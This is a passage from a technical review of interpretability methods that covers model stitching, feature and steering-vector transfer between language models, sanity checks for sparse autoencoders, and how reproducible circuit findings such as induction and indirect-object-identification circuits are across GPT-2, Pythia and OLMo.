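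Direct matching prevents much of the hacking, because it trains the map only to reproduce activations that the receiver would have computed. However, it can make networks that work alike appear different, because it gives equal weight to errors in all directions of activation space, including those that don't affect the receiver's later layers. Csiszárik and colleagues found that it ruined the accuracy of stitched refits at several layers where task loss matching did well. For ViTs, direct matching scored by accuracy identified the corresponding layer in a refit only slightly more often than chance.

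Direct matching can also rate networks as similar when they use different cues. In its last layers, a classifier usually has one cluster of activations per class. If each colour always appears with the same digit, the map can match the digit network's activations by moving each of the colour network's clusters onto the cluster for the corresponding digit, such as red onto zero. Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, confirmed this with a sender that had learned to classify CIFAR-10 images by a single coloured pixel. The sender's deep layers appeared highly similar to those of an ordinary classifier under every way of fitting the map they tested, including direct matching.

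Their alternative uses inputs that the sender cannot tell apart. For each training image x, they start from random noise and adjust it until they have an image x′ for which

‖ f_≤i(x′) − f_≤i(x) ‖ / ‖ f_≤i(x) ‖

is very small. They fit the map on these artificial images, asking it to reproduce what the receiver does with x′, and then test the stitched network on ordinary images.

If the sender uses only one pixel, x′ needs to match the real image only at that pixel, and the rest can remain noise. The receiver, which detects cats and trucks, doesn't recognize anything in x′. The map therefore gets almost the same input as it would for the real image, but has to turn it into the receiver's response to noise. When the stitched network is then given a real cat image, its answers don't match the receiver's. If both networks rely on the same information, both should recognize x′ as a cat, and the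 map should work on real cat images too.

Athanasiadis and colleagues compared four senders with the same CIFAR-10 classifier: the classifier itself, a refit, a network trained first without labels, and the pixel network. With ordinary stitching, all four appeared very similar to the classifier in the deep layers. With the artificial images, similarity fell faster for each sender in that order, quickly dropping to chance for the pixel network. Maps fitted to the true labels worked about as well on the artificial images as on real ones, so the images still belonged to the right classes for the sender. The low scores therefore came from how the receiver responded to the images, as intended.

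The test also exposed maps that used a cue neither network had learned. When the researchers added coloured pixels to the images only while stitching, ordinary maps used the pixels to raise the score. Maps fitted on the artificial images used the pixels much less, often hardly at all.

The lower score for refits may mean that the test is too strict. An image built from noise to suit one network can produce odd responses in another, even if both use the same features on natural images. Athanasiadis and colleagues acknowledge that there is no independent standard of similarity to check their scores against, and they tested only image classifiers. Text would need a different procedure, because tokens can't be adjusted gradually as pixels can.

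Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, argue that one stitch is never enough, because it tests only whether the sender has the information that the receiver needs. The receiver may lack information that the sender has. They therefore fit a map in each direction and use the lower of the two accuracy ratios,

min( accuracy of 1 stitched into 2 / accuracy of 2, accuracy of 2 stitched into 1 / accuracy of 1 ).

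In 12,459 comparisons between layers of 58 vision models, the two directions often gave clearly different results. None of these models was a transformer.

Hernandez and colleagues could stitch distant layers from late to early but not from early to late, a case the two-way rule handles well. An early layer must contain all the information that later layers of its own network use, but an affine map and a few remaining layers may not be able to extract it. Almudévar and Ortega therefore define similarity relative to the maps the analyst allows, so two layers can be different under affine maps but equivalent under more flexible ones.

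However, the rule doesn't help distinguish networks that rely on different cues. The colour and digit networks can be stitched in both directions at some layers. On images where colour and digit always match, both cues carry the same information about the label, so the two networks count as similar by definition.

Almudévar and Ortega also prove that similarity on a detailed task guarantees similarity on any coarser version of it. For example, two networks that are interchangeable on CIFAR-100's 100 classes of photographs are also interchangeable on its 20 broader categories, but the reverse need not hold. Stitching on a task with few classes is therefore a weak test, and language modelling is a much harder one. With GPT-2 small's 768 dimensions, an affine map could send at most 769 clusters to arbitrary positions, so it can't connect two language models just by assigning a cluster to each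 of the roughly 50,000 possible next tokens.

### Moving features between language models

Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, fitted affine maps between the residual streams of a smaller and a larger model from the same family. They fitted the maps in both directions together by direct matching, and added a penalty when mapping an activation to the other model and back did not return the original. The table shows the average next-token prediction loss, where lower is better.

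| Models (smaller, larger) | Smaller alone | Larger alone | Smaller into larger | Larger into smaller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m, Pythia-160m | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 |
| GPT-2 small, GPT-2 medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 |
| Gemma-2 2B, Gemma-2 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 |

Chen and colleagues describe the stitched models' performance as close to that of the originals. This is fair for GPT-2 small stitched into GPT-2 medium, which predicts text about as well as GPT-2 small does by itself, but it overstates the performance of the other two families. The maps preserve a lot of information that the receiver can use, but they also lose a lot. A loss of 3.28 instead of 2.36 means the typical (geometric mean) probability of the correct token is only about 40% of what it was in the 9B model.

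The more interesting part of the study is the transfer of individual features. An SAE has an encoder, which detects features in an activation vector, and a decoder, which writes the corresponding directions. To use a small model's SAE on a large model, the researchers map the large model's activations down to the small model, apply the SAE, and map the result back up. All the added steps are affine, so they can be folded into the SAE's own weights. If the downward map multiplies by P↓ and the upward map by P↑, then

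new encoder = P↓ × old encoder, new decoder = old decoder × P↑,

with matching changes to the constant terms.

Transferred SAEs did better than random ones but clearly worse than SAEs trained on the large model, leaving up to 42% of the variance unexplained. One reason is that a transferred SAE can read and write only as many dimensions as the small model has. But when a transferred SAE was trained further on Pythia-160m, it reached a high level of explained variance with 30% to 50% less computation than a new SAE needed.

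Probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a property from activations, transferred better. Chen and colleagues trained them on Pythia-70m and applied them without retraining to activations mapped down from Pythia-160m. Averaged over eight datasets, these probes were about as accurate as probes trained directly on Pythia-160m. Both models therefore encode these properties in corresponding directions, but a probe can't show whether either model uses them.

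Steering vectors, which are directions that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour, can be transferred between models. For each other language in the European Parliament's proceedings, the team calculated the average difference between activations on English text and on text in that language. They moved these vectors between the two Gemma models, then gave the receiving model English prompts that did not specify a language for the answer. On average, the transferred vectors made it answer in the target language much more often. Some languages transferred almost perfectly and others hardly at all, with more common languages tending to do better. Vectors for following instructions about format transferred less well.

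Moving a named feature from one model to another and checking its effect is stronger evidence than high accuracy for two reasons. First, many different maps can preserve accuracy, including ones that pair red with 0, but very few would turn one model's direction for French into a direction that makes another model write French. Second, Chen and colleagues fitted their maps to activations on general text, without using language labels or the steering vectors' intended effects. A map trained on the final test's labels could have created the effect by itself.

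Successfully transferring a steering vector for French adds little to the evidence from a good fit if the text used to fit the map contains both French and English. A map that reproduces the receiver's activations well for both languages also turns the sender's average difference between them into the receiver's average difference, which is the receiver's own steering vector for French. The fact that a single affine map fits both languages is a real similarity between the models, but the good fit already shows it. The transfer would be stronger evidence if the map worked for a language absent from the text used to fit it.

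The Okafor team could design such a test. They would fit the map on text that never mentions "Ada", then use it to map the first model's direction for "the previous token was Ada" into the second model. In a text about "Ben Lindqvist", they would add the mapped direction at the word "Lindqvist". If the second model has the same mechanism, it should then predict "Lindqvist" after a later "Ada". Adding the mapped direction for "the previous token was Clara" instead should not have that effect. Because the intervention is inside the second model, the result would be evidence about how that model works as well as about its similarity to the first.

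Chen and colleagues came close to this with two kinds of feature that Gurnee and colleagues had found in GPT-2. They transferred two entropy features, which make the model less certain, from GPT-2 small to GPT-2 medium. The features remained unusually large and still pointed mainly in directions that barely affect the ranking of tokens, but this is evidence only about geometry. They did intervene on a transferred attention deactivation feature, which pushes a head's attention towards the first token. Removing it from the input of one later head reduced that head's attention to the first token, as expected, but the feature had the opposite effect on another head, which they could not explain. The later half of GPT-2 medium has almost 200 heads, and a random direction might also affect one of them in the expected way, so the result needs a comparison with random directions.

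They also asked which features transfer best. They had a language model rewrite sentences to keep the structure but change the meaning, and called a feature structural if it was active for every version, as a feature for the last comma in a list would be. Structural features transferred fairly consistently from GPT-2 small to GPT-2 medium, while features for meaning tended to transfer either very well or badly. The larger model may use its extra dimensions for more specific meanings. If so, successful transfer of structural features is weak evidence that a feature for a particular topic would transfer.

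All these transfers were between models of the same family, which share their training data, tokenizer and basic design. They support a model-class claim across differences in size, but leave open whether the features would recur in another developer's model. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) notes that stitching generally works best between similar architectures. A different tokenizer also complicates direct matching, which needs pairs of activations for the same token. If one model's tokenizer splits "Okafor" into two tokens and the other's splits it into three, the analyst has to decide which activations correspond before fitting the map, and that decision can affect how well the models appear to agree.

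## Checks on the method: random networks and repeated analyses of one model

Researchers can estimate how much of the agreement between two models comes from their method by testing it on cases where they know what it should report. One check is to apply it to a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. If the method gives the same result there as on a trained network, that result cannot support a claim about learning, however many trained networks share it. Another check is to analyse one model twice, changing only something that should not matter, such as the random seed used in the analysis. If the two analyses disagree, a similar disagreement between two models may come from the method.

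Sparse autoencoders and automated circuit discovery are two of the main tools for comparing models, and each has done poorly on at least one of these checks.

### Matching latents between language models

SAEs have provided much of the evidence that language models share features. Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, compared eight pairs of models, including Pythia-70m with Pythia-160m and Gemma-2-2B with Gemma-2-9B. They expected that even if two SAEs learn different latents, the latents with counterparts would have a similar arrangement in both models. Their main comparisons had four steps:

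1. Run the same text, at most 30,000 tokens, through both models and record every latent's activations.
2. Pair each latent in one SAE with the latent in the other whose activations correlate with its own most strongly.
3. Drop pairs that respond mainly to punctuation, spaces or end-of-text markers, pairs whose top five tokens have no word in common, and cases where several latents have the same partner.
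4. Compare the directions of the remaining latents, using measures that rotation does not affect.

SVCCA reduces each set of directions to its main dimensions, finds the linear combinations that correlate best between the two sets, and averages those correlations. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) tests whether latents that are far apart in one model are also far apart in the other.

About 20% of the pairs typically survived step 3. For middle layers of the two Gemma-2 models, SVCCA was 0.70, compared with 0.009 when the researchers paired the same latents at random. RSA was only 0.195, but random pairing gave almost zero. Latents for related words also matched well as groups. In one pair of Pythia layers, the 24 latents for emotion words scored 0.83 and the 32 for countries scored 0.72, compared with about 0.15 for random pairings. But in a comparison of Gemma-1-2B with Gemma-2-2B,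 the countries scored 0.39, which was not significantly better than random pairing.

These results are good evidence that latents with similar activations also have similar relations to one another in both models. But they cover a fifth of the latents, selected partly because both partners respond to some of the same words. Random pairing also can't show that training caused the similarity, because both models receive the same tokens and a network may distinguish words without having learned anything about them.

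### Interpretable latents in untrained transformers

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested SAEs on networks that have learned nothing. They scored latents by automatic interpretability, a common measure of SAE quality. A language model reads texts that strongly activate a latent and writes an explanation of the latent. It is then given texts with some tokens marked and judges, from the explanation alone, whether those are the tokens that activate the latent. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

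The researchers trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on several random versions of each. One version was the model before training. In others, random numbers with the same mean and variance replaced the trained weights, either everywhere or everywhere except in the token vectors. As a negative control, they also ran the trained model with a new random vector for every occurrence of a token, so two occurrences of "the" had different vectors.

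In the largest model, scores for the trained and random versions largely overlapped, while the negative control was near chance. The trained version had a clearer advantage in the smallest models. An analyst who found that most latents were interpretable in five large models would have very little evidence that the models had learned the same features, or any features, because the Bayes factor for each model would be close to 1.

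A likely reason is that a random network still gives each token a consistent vector, and its layers can preserve the differences between tokens. A latent that is active only on "Ada" is easy to explain even if the network has learned nothing about names. Heap and colleagues found support for this by measuring how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. In trained models the spread increased with depth, as expected if later layers represent more abstract properties. In random models it was mostly lower and did not increase. Trained models do seem to have more abstract latents, but this does not raise their interpretability score.

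Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and made part of the SAE random instead. They froze either the encoder or the decoder at its random starting values. In a milder version, decoder directions could move during training, but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting values. The scores for these baselines were close to those of ordinary SAEs:

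| Measure | Ordinary SAE | SAE with a random part |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Automatic interpretability | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Predicting a concept from a few latents | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

These baselines are only partly random, because the rest of the SAE trains as usual. With a frozen decoder, the encoder can still learn when each latent should be active, which is what the interpretability score measures. The results therefore show that an SAE can score well without finding the right directions, but not that it learns nothing useful.

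The SAEs for Gemma-2-2B had 73,728 latents in 2,304 dimensions. If their random starting directions are spread evenly, a rough calculation puts the one nearest to any given feature typically about 85 degrees away. A latent that must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting direction can turn by at most 37 degrees, so it would still be at least about 48 degrees from the feature, a cosine of no more than 0.67. Researchers often count two latents as the same only if their cosine is at least 0.7, so by that standard the SAE would usually miss the feature.

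Korznikov and colleagues also tested ordinary SAEs on artificial data built from 3,200 known directions, with about 20 active at a time. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real models, all four SAE types explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them found only 7% to 9% of the true directions. The fourth, TopK, found 43%. Nearly all the directions they found were among the most common. When every direction was equally common, TopK found 99.9% and the other types found almost none. So two SAEs of the weaker types could agree on the common features of two models while both missed more than 90% of all the features.

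### Retraining the autoencoder on one model

One can check whether an SAE analysis is repeatable by training a second SAE on the same model with a different seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025) did this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, using the same training data in the same order. They used the Hungarian algorithm to find the one-to-one matching between the two SAEs' latents with the highest average similarity, once for the encoder vectors and once for the decoder vectors. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner in both matchings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

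Two SAEs with 131,000 latents, trained on Llama 3 8B from different seeds, shared only 30% of their latents. Two with 32,768 latents, trained on Pythia-160M, shared 42%. When nine SAEs were trained on the Pythia model, about 35% of a typical SAE's latents still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Overlap was lower for larger dictionaries, as in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, and lower when more latents could be active at once. It was higher after longer training.

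Many of the unmatched latents were easy to interpret. In one SAE, a latent responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its explanation scored 0.865. The latent paired with it in the other SAE had an unrelated explanation, and its cosine similarity to the first was only 0.10. An analyst comparing two language models could mistake a mismatch like this for a difference between the models.

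Lan and colleagues suggest that the unmatched latents in their study may reflect features that only one model has, or limits of SAEs. Without the match rate for two SAEs on one model, under the same pairing and filtering rules, nobody can say how much each contributes.

A shared seed can also create agreement. Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in Gemma Scope, a large public collection, was initialised with the same seed. Paulo and Belrose warn that an earlier study probably depended on this shared seed when it successfully matched latents between neighbouring layers. Lan and colleagues also used Gemma SAEs from this collection. The activation vectors of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B differ in dimension, so a shared seed need not have started their latents in corresponding directions, and its effect on those scores is unclear.

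### Stable latents and small dictionaries

The low match rates do not mean that SAEs find nothing reproducible. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* gives each latent its own stability score. For an SAE trained on the residual stream of GPT-2, the score of latent i is

p_i = (number of other SAEs containing a latent with cosine ≥ 0.7) / (number of other SAEs).

With 96 seeds and 16,384 latents per SAE, about 52% of latents reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and about 10% in at most 5% of them. The average latent reappeared in about three-quarters. (This rule is looser than that of Paulo and Belrose, because it considers only decoder directions and several latents can have the same match.)

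Unstable latents were active less than half as often as stable ones, so the researchers removed four unstable latents for every stable one. Removing the stable latents still did much more damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions. Automatic explanations described 39% of the unstable latents in terms of substrings, such as fragments of words, compared with 11% of the stable ones.

The paper also suggests that the unstable latents arise when a model encodes several related features in a single plane. An SAE can describe activations in that plane using many different sets of directions, and the seed may determine which set it learns. Two SAEs can therefore have different latents that cover the same plane. In an artificial example with 80 ordinary features and 20 confined to a plane, retrained SAEs recovered the ordinary features almost perfectly, but latents for the other 20 reappeared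 only about a quarter of the time.

In GPT-2, the main dimensions spanned by one seed's unstable latents also fitted the unstable latents of other seeds well. However, the effective dimension of these latents is roughly 60% of that of the activation space. A random subspace of that size would capture about 60% of the variance of directions spread evenly through the space, so some overlap is expected by chance. The planes in the artificial example are much smaller than any subspace reported in the paper for GPT-2.

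Stability also distinguishes trained networks from random ones, which automatic interpretability scores fail to do. When the researchers trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable latents fell sharply, although latents could still get high interpretability scores. This counts against the idea that a random transformer contains a fixed list of clean single-token features, because if it did, retrained SAEs should have found the same ones.

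Stability is therefore useful for choosing which latents to compare across models. If a latent reappears in almost every SAE trained on model A but in none of several SAEs trained on model B, the difference probably lies in the models. If it appears in only one SAE trained on A, its absence from B is very weak evidence that the models differ.

Another way to get stable latents is to train an SAE with fewer of them. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) used an SAE with just 15 latents to sort the sentences in a model's written reasoning into types, such as checking a result. They trained it on activations averaged over each sentence. When they retrained it with five seeds, an average of 14 of the 15 latents (93.3%) had a match under a protocol based on Paulo and Belrose's.

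A dictionary this small describes only the broadest differences between sentences, so its stability doesn't carry over to the tens of thousands of latents in an ordinary SAE. A stable latent may also have no effect on the model's behaviour. Venhoff and colleagues point out that SAEs find directions that explain variance but may not have causal effects, so they trained a separate set of vectors to change a model's reasoning.

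### Several circuits that pass the same tests

Repeated circuit analyses of one network can disagree because the network can contain more than one correct circuit. Suppose a model has two previous-token heads, and either one is enough to complete "Ada" with "Okafor". An automated search that removes components one at a time will remove the first head it tests, because the other is enough for the prediction, and then keep the second, because removing both breaks the prediction. Testing the heads in the opposite order gives a different circuit that also reproduces the model's behaviour. Two identical models could therefore appear to use different heads.

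In an extreme case, Méloux and colleagues found 85 subnetworks in a small XOR network that each computed XOR on their own. When they increased the size of the two hidden layers from two to five neurons each, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000, counting each interpretation of each circuit. No network had exactly one explanation. Some of these explanations may be trivial variants, because adding an idle connection to a working circuit often produces another working circuit.

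In a stricter test, Méloux and colleagues wrote down two algorithms for XOR and looked for neurons that could represent each algorithm's intermediate steps. They then patched those neurons and checked whether the output changed as it should under that algorithm. Both algorithms passed perfectly, in a total of 159 different placements. The algorithms can't both be the unique explanation of the network, so even a perfect score on an intervention test may not identify the mechanism.

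Circuit discovery in language models also depends on which examples the analyst happens to use. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat a circuit as an estimate from a sample, much like an average in a survey. They drew 100 new datasets from the original one with replacement, a procedure called bootstrapping, and ran the whole discovery process on each. They compared the resulting circuits by their Jaccard index,

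J = (connections in both circuits) / (connections in at least one).

Averaged over three models and three tasks, J was 0.561. Two circuits of equal size with that score share about 72% of their connections. Newly generated datasets gave more similar circuits, with J at 0.790. Ordinary sampling noise should affect both procedures about equally, so something else, such as dataset size, probably contributed to the difference.

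Part of the variation comes from the model itself. In GPT-2 small, the researchers measured the exact effect of each connection by patching it separately for every input. The standard deviation of that effect across inputs was often about half its mean. With a faster gradient-based approximation, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

The analyst's settings mattered even more. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, on a task where the model must name a later year than the one in the prompt, one combination of settings produced a circuit with 10 connections and another produced one with 28. The two circuits shared only three connections. Each disagreed with the full model on about 20% of inputs, so accuracy was no basis for choosing between them.

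The study's results on a task about identifying the recipient of an object are less informative, because the same model's circuits disagreed with the full model on at least 69% of inputs. Such poor circuits can be expected to vary, and their instability is weak evidence about circuits that work. Méloux and colleagues also stress that instability does not prove that several correct circuits exist, since more data or better estimates might reduce it. They tentatively suggest that researchers call a circuit stable only if its average J is above 0.8 in at least 100 bootstrap samples.

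### Different connections, same computation

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) asked whether circuits that look different also work differently. They studied copying, which is also what the Okafor circuit does. The model sees five unrelated words followed by a target word, then ten other words, then the first five again, and has to predict the target. They sorted words into four bands by how often they occur in the training data, and added a control condition that mixed all four. They extracted circuits for every condition in five Pythia models, with three independently generated datasets each, which gave 75 circuits.

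The models initially seemed to use different circuits for rare and common words. In Pythia-1.4b, circuits from different frequency bands had an average J of 0.366. Only 15% of the connections found in at least one condition appeared in all five. Circuits for rare words were usually larger, and they worked better on common words than circuits for common words did on rare ones.

Repeated extractions from the same band in Pythia-1.4b produced circuits with an average J of 0.385, so most of the apparent difference between bands also appeared within a band. The remaining gap was statistically significant in all five models but never exceeded 0.032.

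The researchers then tested what the differing connections do. They started with the connections found in every condition, added those found in only one band, and measured how much accuracy improved on each band. Their transfer efficiency is

TE = (average improvement on the other conditions) / (improvement on the band where the connections were found).

If connections from the rare-word circuit raised accuracy by 0.50 on rare words and by 0.45 on average elsewhere, TE would be 90%. The measured values ranged from 81% to 97%, so the supposedly specialised connections helped with almost everything. Only 1% to 2% of them recurred when the researchers repeated the extraction. In every model above 70 million parameters, the connections found in most conditions were enough to reach at least 99% of the circuit's accuracy. Swapping internal activations between bands also gave no sign of separate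 mechanisms.

Bayat Makou and colleagues also checked that their test could detect a difference, because a test that never detects one would also have found none between frequency bands. They trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another. In six of these models, ablations had confirmed that the two rules relied on different components, and the circuit analysis found differences in both structure and function. This makes the absence of a difference between frequency bands much more convincing, though the test could still miss very small effects or specialisation inside individual components.

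Connections between previous-token heads and induction heads were among the most consistent, with 85% to 100% of them present in every condition. Much of the variation came from heads with diffuse attention and heads that attend mainly to the first token. In the Okafor case, these results suggest checking for the copying heads and their connection before comparing full lists of edges.

The study also shows how an evaluation can make a circuit look better than it is. When testing a circuit, researchers often keep all the outgoing connections of its components, including those the discovery method rejected. This raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections. Under the looser test, circuits that lack essential connections could all appear to work, and so seem more alike in function than they are.

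### The same components for different tasks

A circuit that recurs reliably may still have little to do with the task. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) extracted circuits from five models for six tasks, ranging from addition to science questions. For each input, they selected the 10% of attention heads and MLP blocks with the highest importance scores. A task's circuit consisted of the components selected for at least half of its inputs. They then repeated the analysis with individual MLP neurons as the units.

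| | Heads and MLP blocks | MLP neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Median share of one input's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Extra accuracy lost by disabling the task's own circuit instead of another task's | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |

Circuits made of heads and blocks were consistent within a task but not specific to it. Disabling another task's circuit hurt a model's performance on a task almost as much as disabling that task's own circuit. Neuron circuits were specific to their task, but most of their neurons changed from one input to the next. In Gemma-2-2B, circuits made of SAE latents behaved much like neuron circuits.

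In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to the circuits for all six tasks. Fourteen were MLP blocks, which probably do general processing that every task needs. The other three were attention heads, one of which attended mainly to the token that marks the beginning of the text. If the Okafor team found many MLP blocks and a head of this kind in both of two models' circuits for one behaviour, they would be almost as likely to find the same match for any other behaviour.

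The circuits depended more on the attribution method than on the task. Two methods applied to the same task gave circuits with an average J of 0.23, while one of those methods applied to two different tasks gave 0.56. A team using that method on several models could find similar circuits because the method tends to select certain components. Two teams using different methods on one model could also report different circuits for the same behaviour.

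### Correcting for both kinds of error

The method can thus produce false agreement and false disagreement, sometimes in the same comparison. Both checks can be combined in a rough correction. Let o be the match rate between two models. Let f be the rate when the models have nothing relevant in common, estimated from random networks or an unrelated task, and let c be the rate for repeated analyses of one model. If a share u of the findings is really common to both models, then

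o = u·c + (1 − u)·f, and so u = (o − f)/(c − f).

This resembles the calibration of similarity scores by shuffling, except that the highest attainable score is c instead of 1.

Suppose 30% of latents match between two models, and 42% match when the analyst retrains the SAE on one model. If f is 5%, then u is 0.68, so the raw match rate greatly understates the agreement. If f is 25%, u is only 0.29, and most of the matches would have occurred anyway. The estimate is crude because it assumes the method finds every feature equally easily, whereas SAEs find common features much more reliably than rare ones. Researchers could reduce this problem by estimating u separately for common and rare latents.

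Neither check detects an interpretation that is wrong in the same way for every trained network. For example, a researcher might mistake a head that attends to the previous word for one that works out word meanings. A random network would not contain the previous-word head, and repeated analyses of one model would find it every time.

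## Replications of circuits across model families

Models from different developers differ in architecture, data, tokenizer and training recipe, so a circuit that recurs in them holds across many more changes than one that recurs in refits. But recurrence is harder to identify, because a head in one model has no natural counterpart in a model with a different number of layers and heads.

### Induction heads

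Induction heads have the longest record of replication. When a text contains "Ada Okafor" and later repeats "Ada", a previous-token head marks "Okafor" as the word after "Ada", and the induction head later uses that mark to find "Okafor" and copy it.

Olsson and colleagues found induction heads in transformers of every size they studied, except those with only one layer. An induction head uses the output of a previous-token head, which has to be in an earlier layer. The induction heads formed during a short period early in training, visible as a bump in the loss curve. In the same period the models gained most of their in-context learning, measured as the loss on the 500th token of a text minus the loss on the 50th. When the researchers changed the architecture so that the heads formed at a different time, the gain in in-context learning occurred at that time too.

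The causal evidence linking induction heads to in-context learning is strongest for small attention-only models. For small models with MLPs, there is strong causal evidence that induction heads contribute to in-context learning, but weaker evidence that they account for most of it. For large models, the evidence is mainly correlational.

In the survey of 34 models, the researchers identify induction heads only by their behaviour on repeated random tokens, because analysing weights is much harder in large models. A head could pass that test without receiving anything from a previous-token head. The survey is therefore very good evidence that heads with this role recur, but weaker evidence that the same two-step circuit produces them.

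### What counts as a replication

A team that reports a replication could be using any of three standards.

| Standard | What has to recur | In the Okafor case |
|---|---|---|
| Same components | heads that correspond one to one, with the same connections | each head in the first model has a partner in the second, and the partners connect in the same way |
| Same roles | heads of the same types, wherever they are and however many there are | both models have previous-token heads and induction heads, and both fail without them |
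| Same algorithm under intervention | the same intermediate results, used in the same way | if researchers change "the previous token was Ada" to "the previous token was Clara" at the word "Okafor", both models complete a later "Clara" with "Okafor" |

Matching components across model families is rarely realistic. Even the rough location of a function can differ. *What, Where, and How* (2026) finds code structure in early layers of a DeepSeek model and in late layers of a Qwen model.

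The intervention standard is usually the right one for a claim about how a class of models does a task, since it tests the explanation itself and does not depend on where the parts are in each model. The team should write down the intermediate results and their predicted effects before examining the second model, because an analyst who chooses the level of description afterwards can nearly always find one at which the two models agree.

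### Indirect object identification in GPT-2 and Pythia

The most studied case after induction is indirect object identification. Given "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", a model should continue with "Mary". Researchers usually score it by the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Kevin Wang and colleagues worked out how GPT-2 small does this in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2023). In outline:

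1. Duplicate-token heads and induction heads detect that "John" has occurred twice. Previous-token heads supply the induction heads.
2. S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject) use this information to steer later heads away from "John".
3. Name-mover heads attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it to the output.

GPT-2 small also has copy suppression heads, which work against the correct answer by lowering the probability of names that the model already predicts strongly.

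Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, followed this circuit through the training of Pythia models with 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They used path patching, which changes what one component sends to another along a chosen route and leaves the other routes alone. Each step of the algorithm got a score:

score = (effect of ablating the heads with the expected role) / (effect of ablating every component that could affect the same step).

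In Pythia-160m, the algorithm stayed the same during training while the heads that implemented it changed. Head 6 of layer 4 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at 30 billion. Other heads took over, and the model's performance held steady. The scores for the algorithm's three steps were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the name movers and copy suppression heads together. They did not change sharply when heads swapped roles. If replication requires the same components, the circuit fails to replicate even between two stages of one model's training.

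The larger Pythia models also had high scores. The circuit in Pythia-160m had no duplicate-token heads, although circuits in other sizes did. Copy suppression heads helped in Pythia because they mostly lowered the probability of "John". The same type of head can therefore appear in different models but have opposite effects on the answer.

A circuit's persistence through training is weak evidence for a claim about a class of models, since each checkpoint starts from the weights of the one before. Agreement across model sizes is better evidence, though all the Pythia models share a design and a training set, as Tigges and colleagues acknowledge.

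Their scores also lack a null baseline. At each checkpoint, the team kept only heads that passed a test for their role and whose removal reduced the model's preference for "Mary", so these heads were bound to explain part of the effect. A useful baseline would be how much of the effect an equal number of influential heads with other roles would explain.

### The same task in OLMo and OLMoE

Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, compared Pythia 1B with OLMo 1B and OLMoE, which were both trained on a different text collection from Pythia's. OLMo 1B is an ordinary transformer, while OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only 8 of the 64 alternative MLPs in a layer. All three models prefer the correct name on more than 99% of prompts.

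Xu selected heads by their attention patterns. The name-mover candidates, for example, were the five heads that most favoured the correct name over the other one when attending from the last position. Xu then replaced each group's outputs with their average and measured the change in accuracy, in percentage points:

| Heads disabled | Pythia 1B (90.4% before) | OLMo 1B (87.8% before) | OLMoE (58.6% before) |
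|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | −82 | +6 | +26 |
| Induction heads | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| Name-mover candidates | +7 | −17 | −18 |
| S-inhibition candidates | −33 | −32 | +1 |

A different type of head matters most in each model, and Xu concludes that specific circuits do not carry over between model families.

However, every type of head in the table belongs to the GPT-2 circuit. If all three models used that algorithm but had spare heads at different steps, disabling one step would reduce performance in some models and not others. Two of Xu's own results support this explanation. Disabling the name-mover candidates alone improved Pythia's performance, but disabling them together with the S-inhibition candidates cut its accuracy to 37.6% and made it prefer "John". In OLMoE, disabling the S-inhibition candidates left accuracy unchanged but shrank the correct name's lead in logits from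 3.95 to 0.95.

Spare heads do not explain all of the results. In the GPT-2 account, previous-token heads matter because they pass information to the induction heads. Pythia fails almost completely without its previous-token heads, but performs almost as well without the induction heads that Xu identified. Either other components also use that information, or Xu missed the induction heads that matter for this task.

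The result for Pythia's name movers also seems to contradict Tigges and colleagues, who found them essential, but the two studies probably examined different heads. Tigges and colleagues counted a head as a name mover only if removing it reduced the preference for the correct name, which excluded any head whose removal increased that preference. Xu required only that a head have a particular attention pattern, which a copy suppression head might share.

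Another of Xu's tasks shows that attention patterns can be misleading. Given "Anna lives in Paris. Tom lives in Rome. Anna lives in", a model should answer "Paris". Xu disabled the five Pythia heads whose attention best fitted the task, and accuracy rose from 49% to 86.4%. Four of the five attended mainly to the first token, whatever the task.

On the task about cities, previous-token heads mattered most in both OLMo and OLMoE. Disabling them removed 32 of OLMo's 79 percentage points and 38 of OLMoE's 91, about two-fifths in each case. These results do not quite support Xu's summary that no two of the twelve combinations of task and model share the same most important head type with a similar effect.

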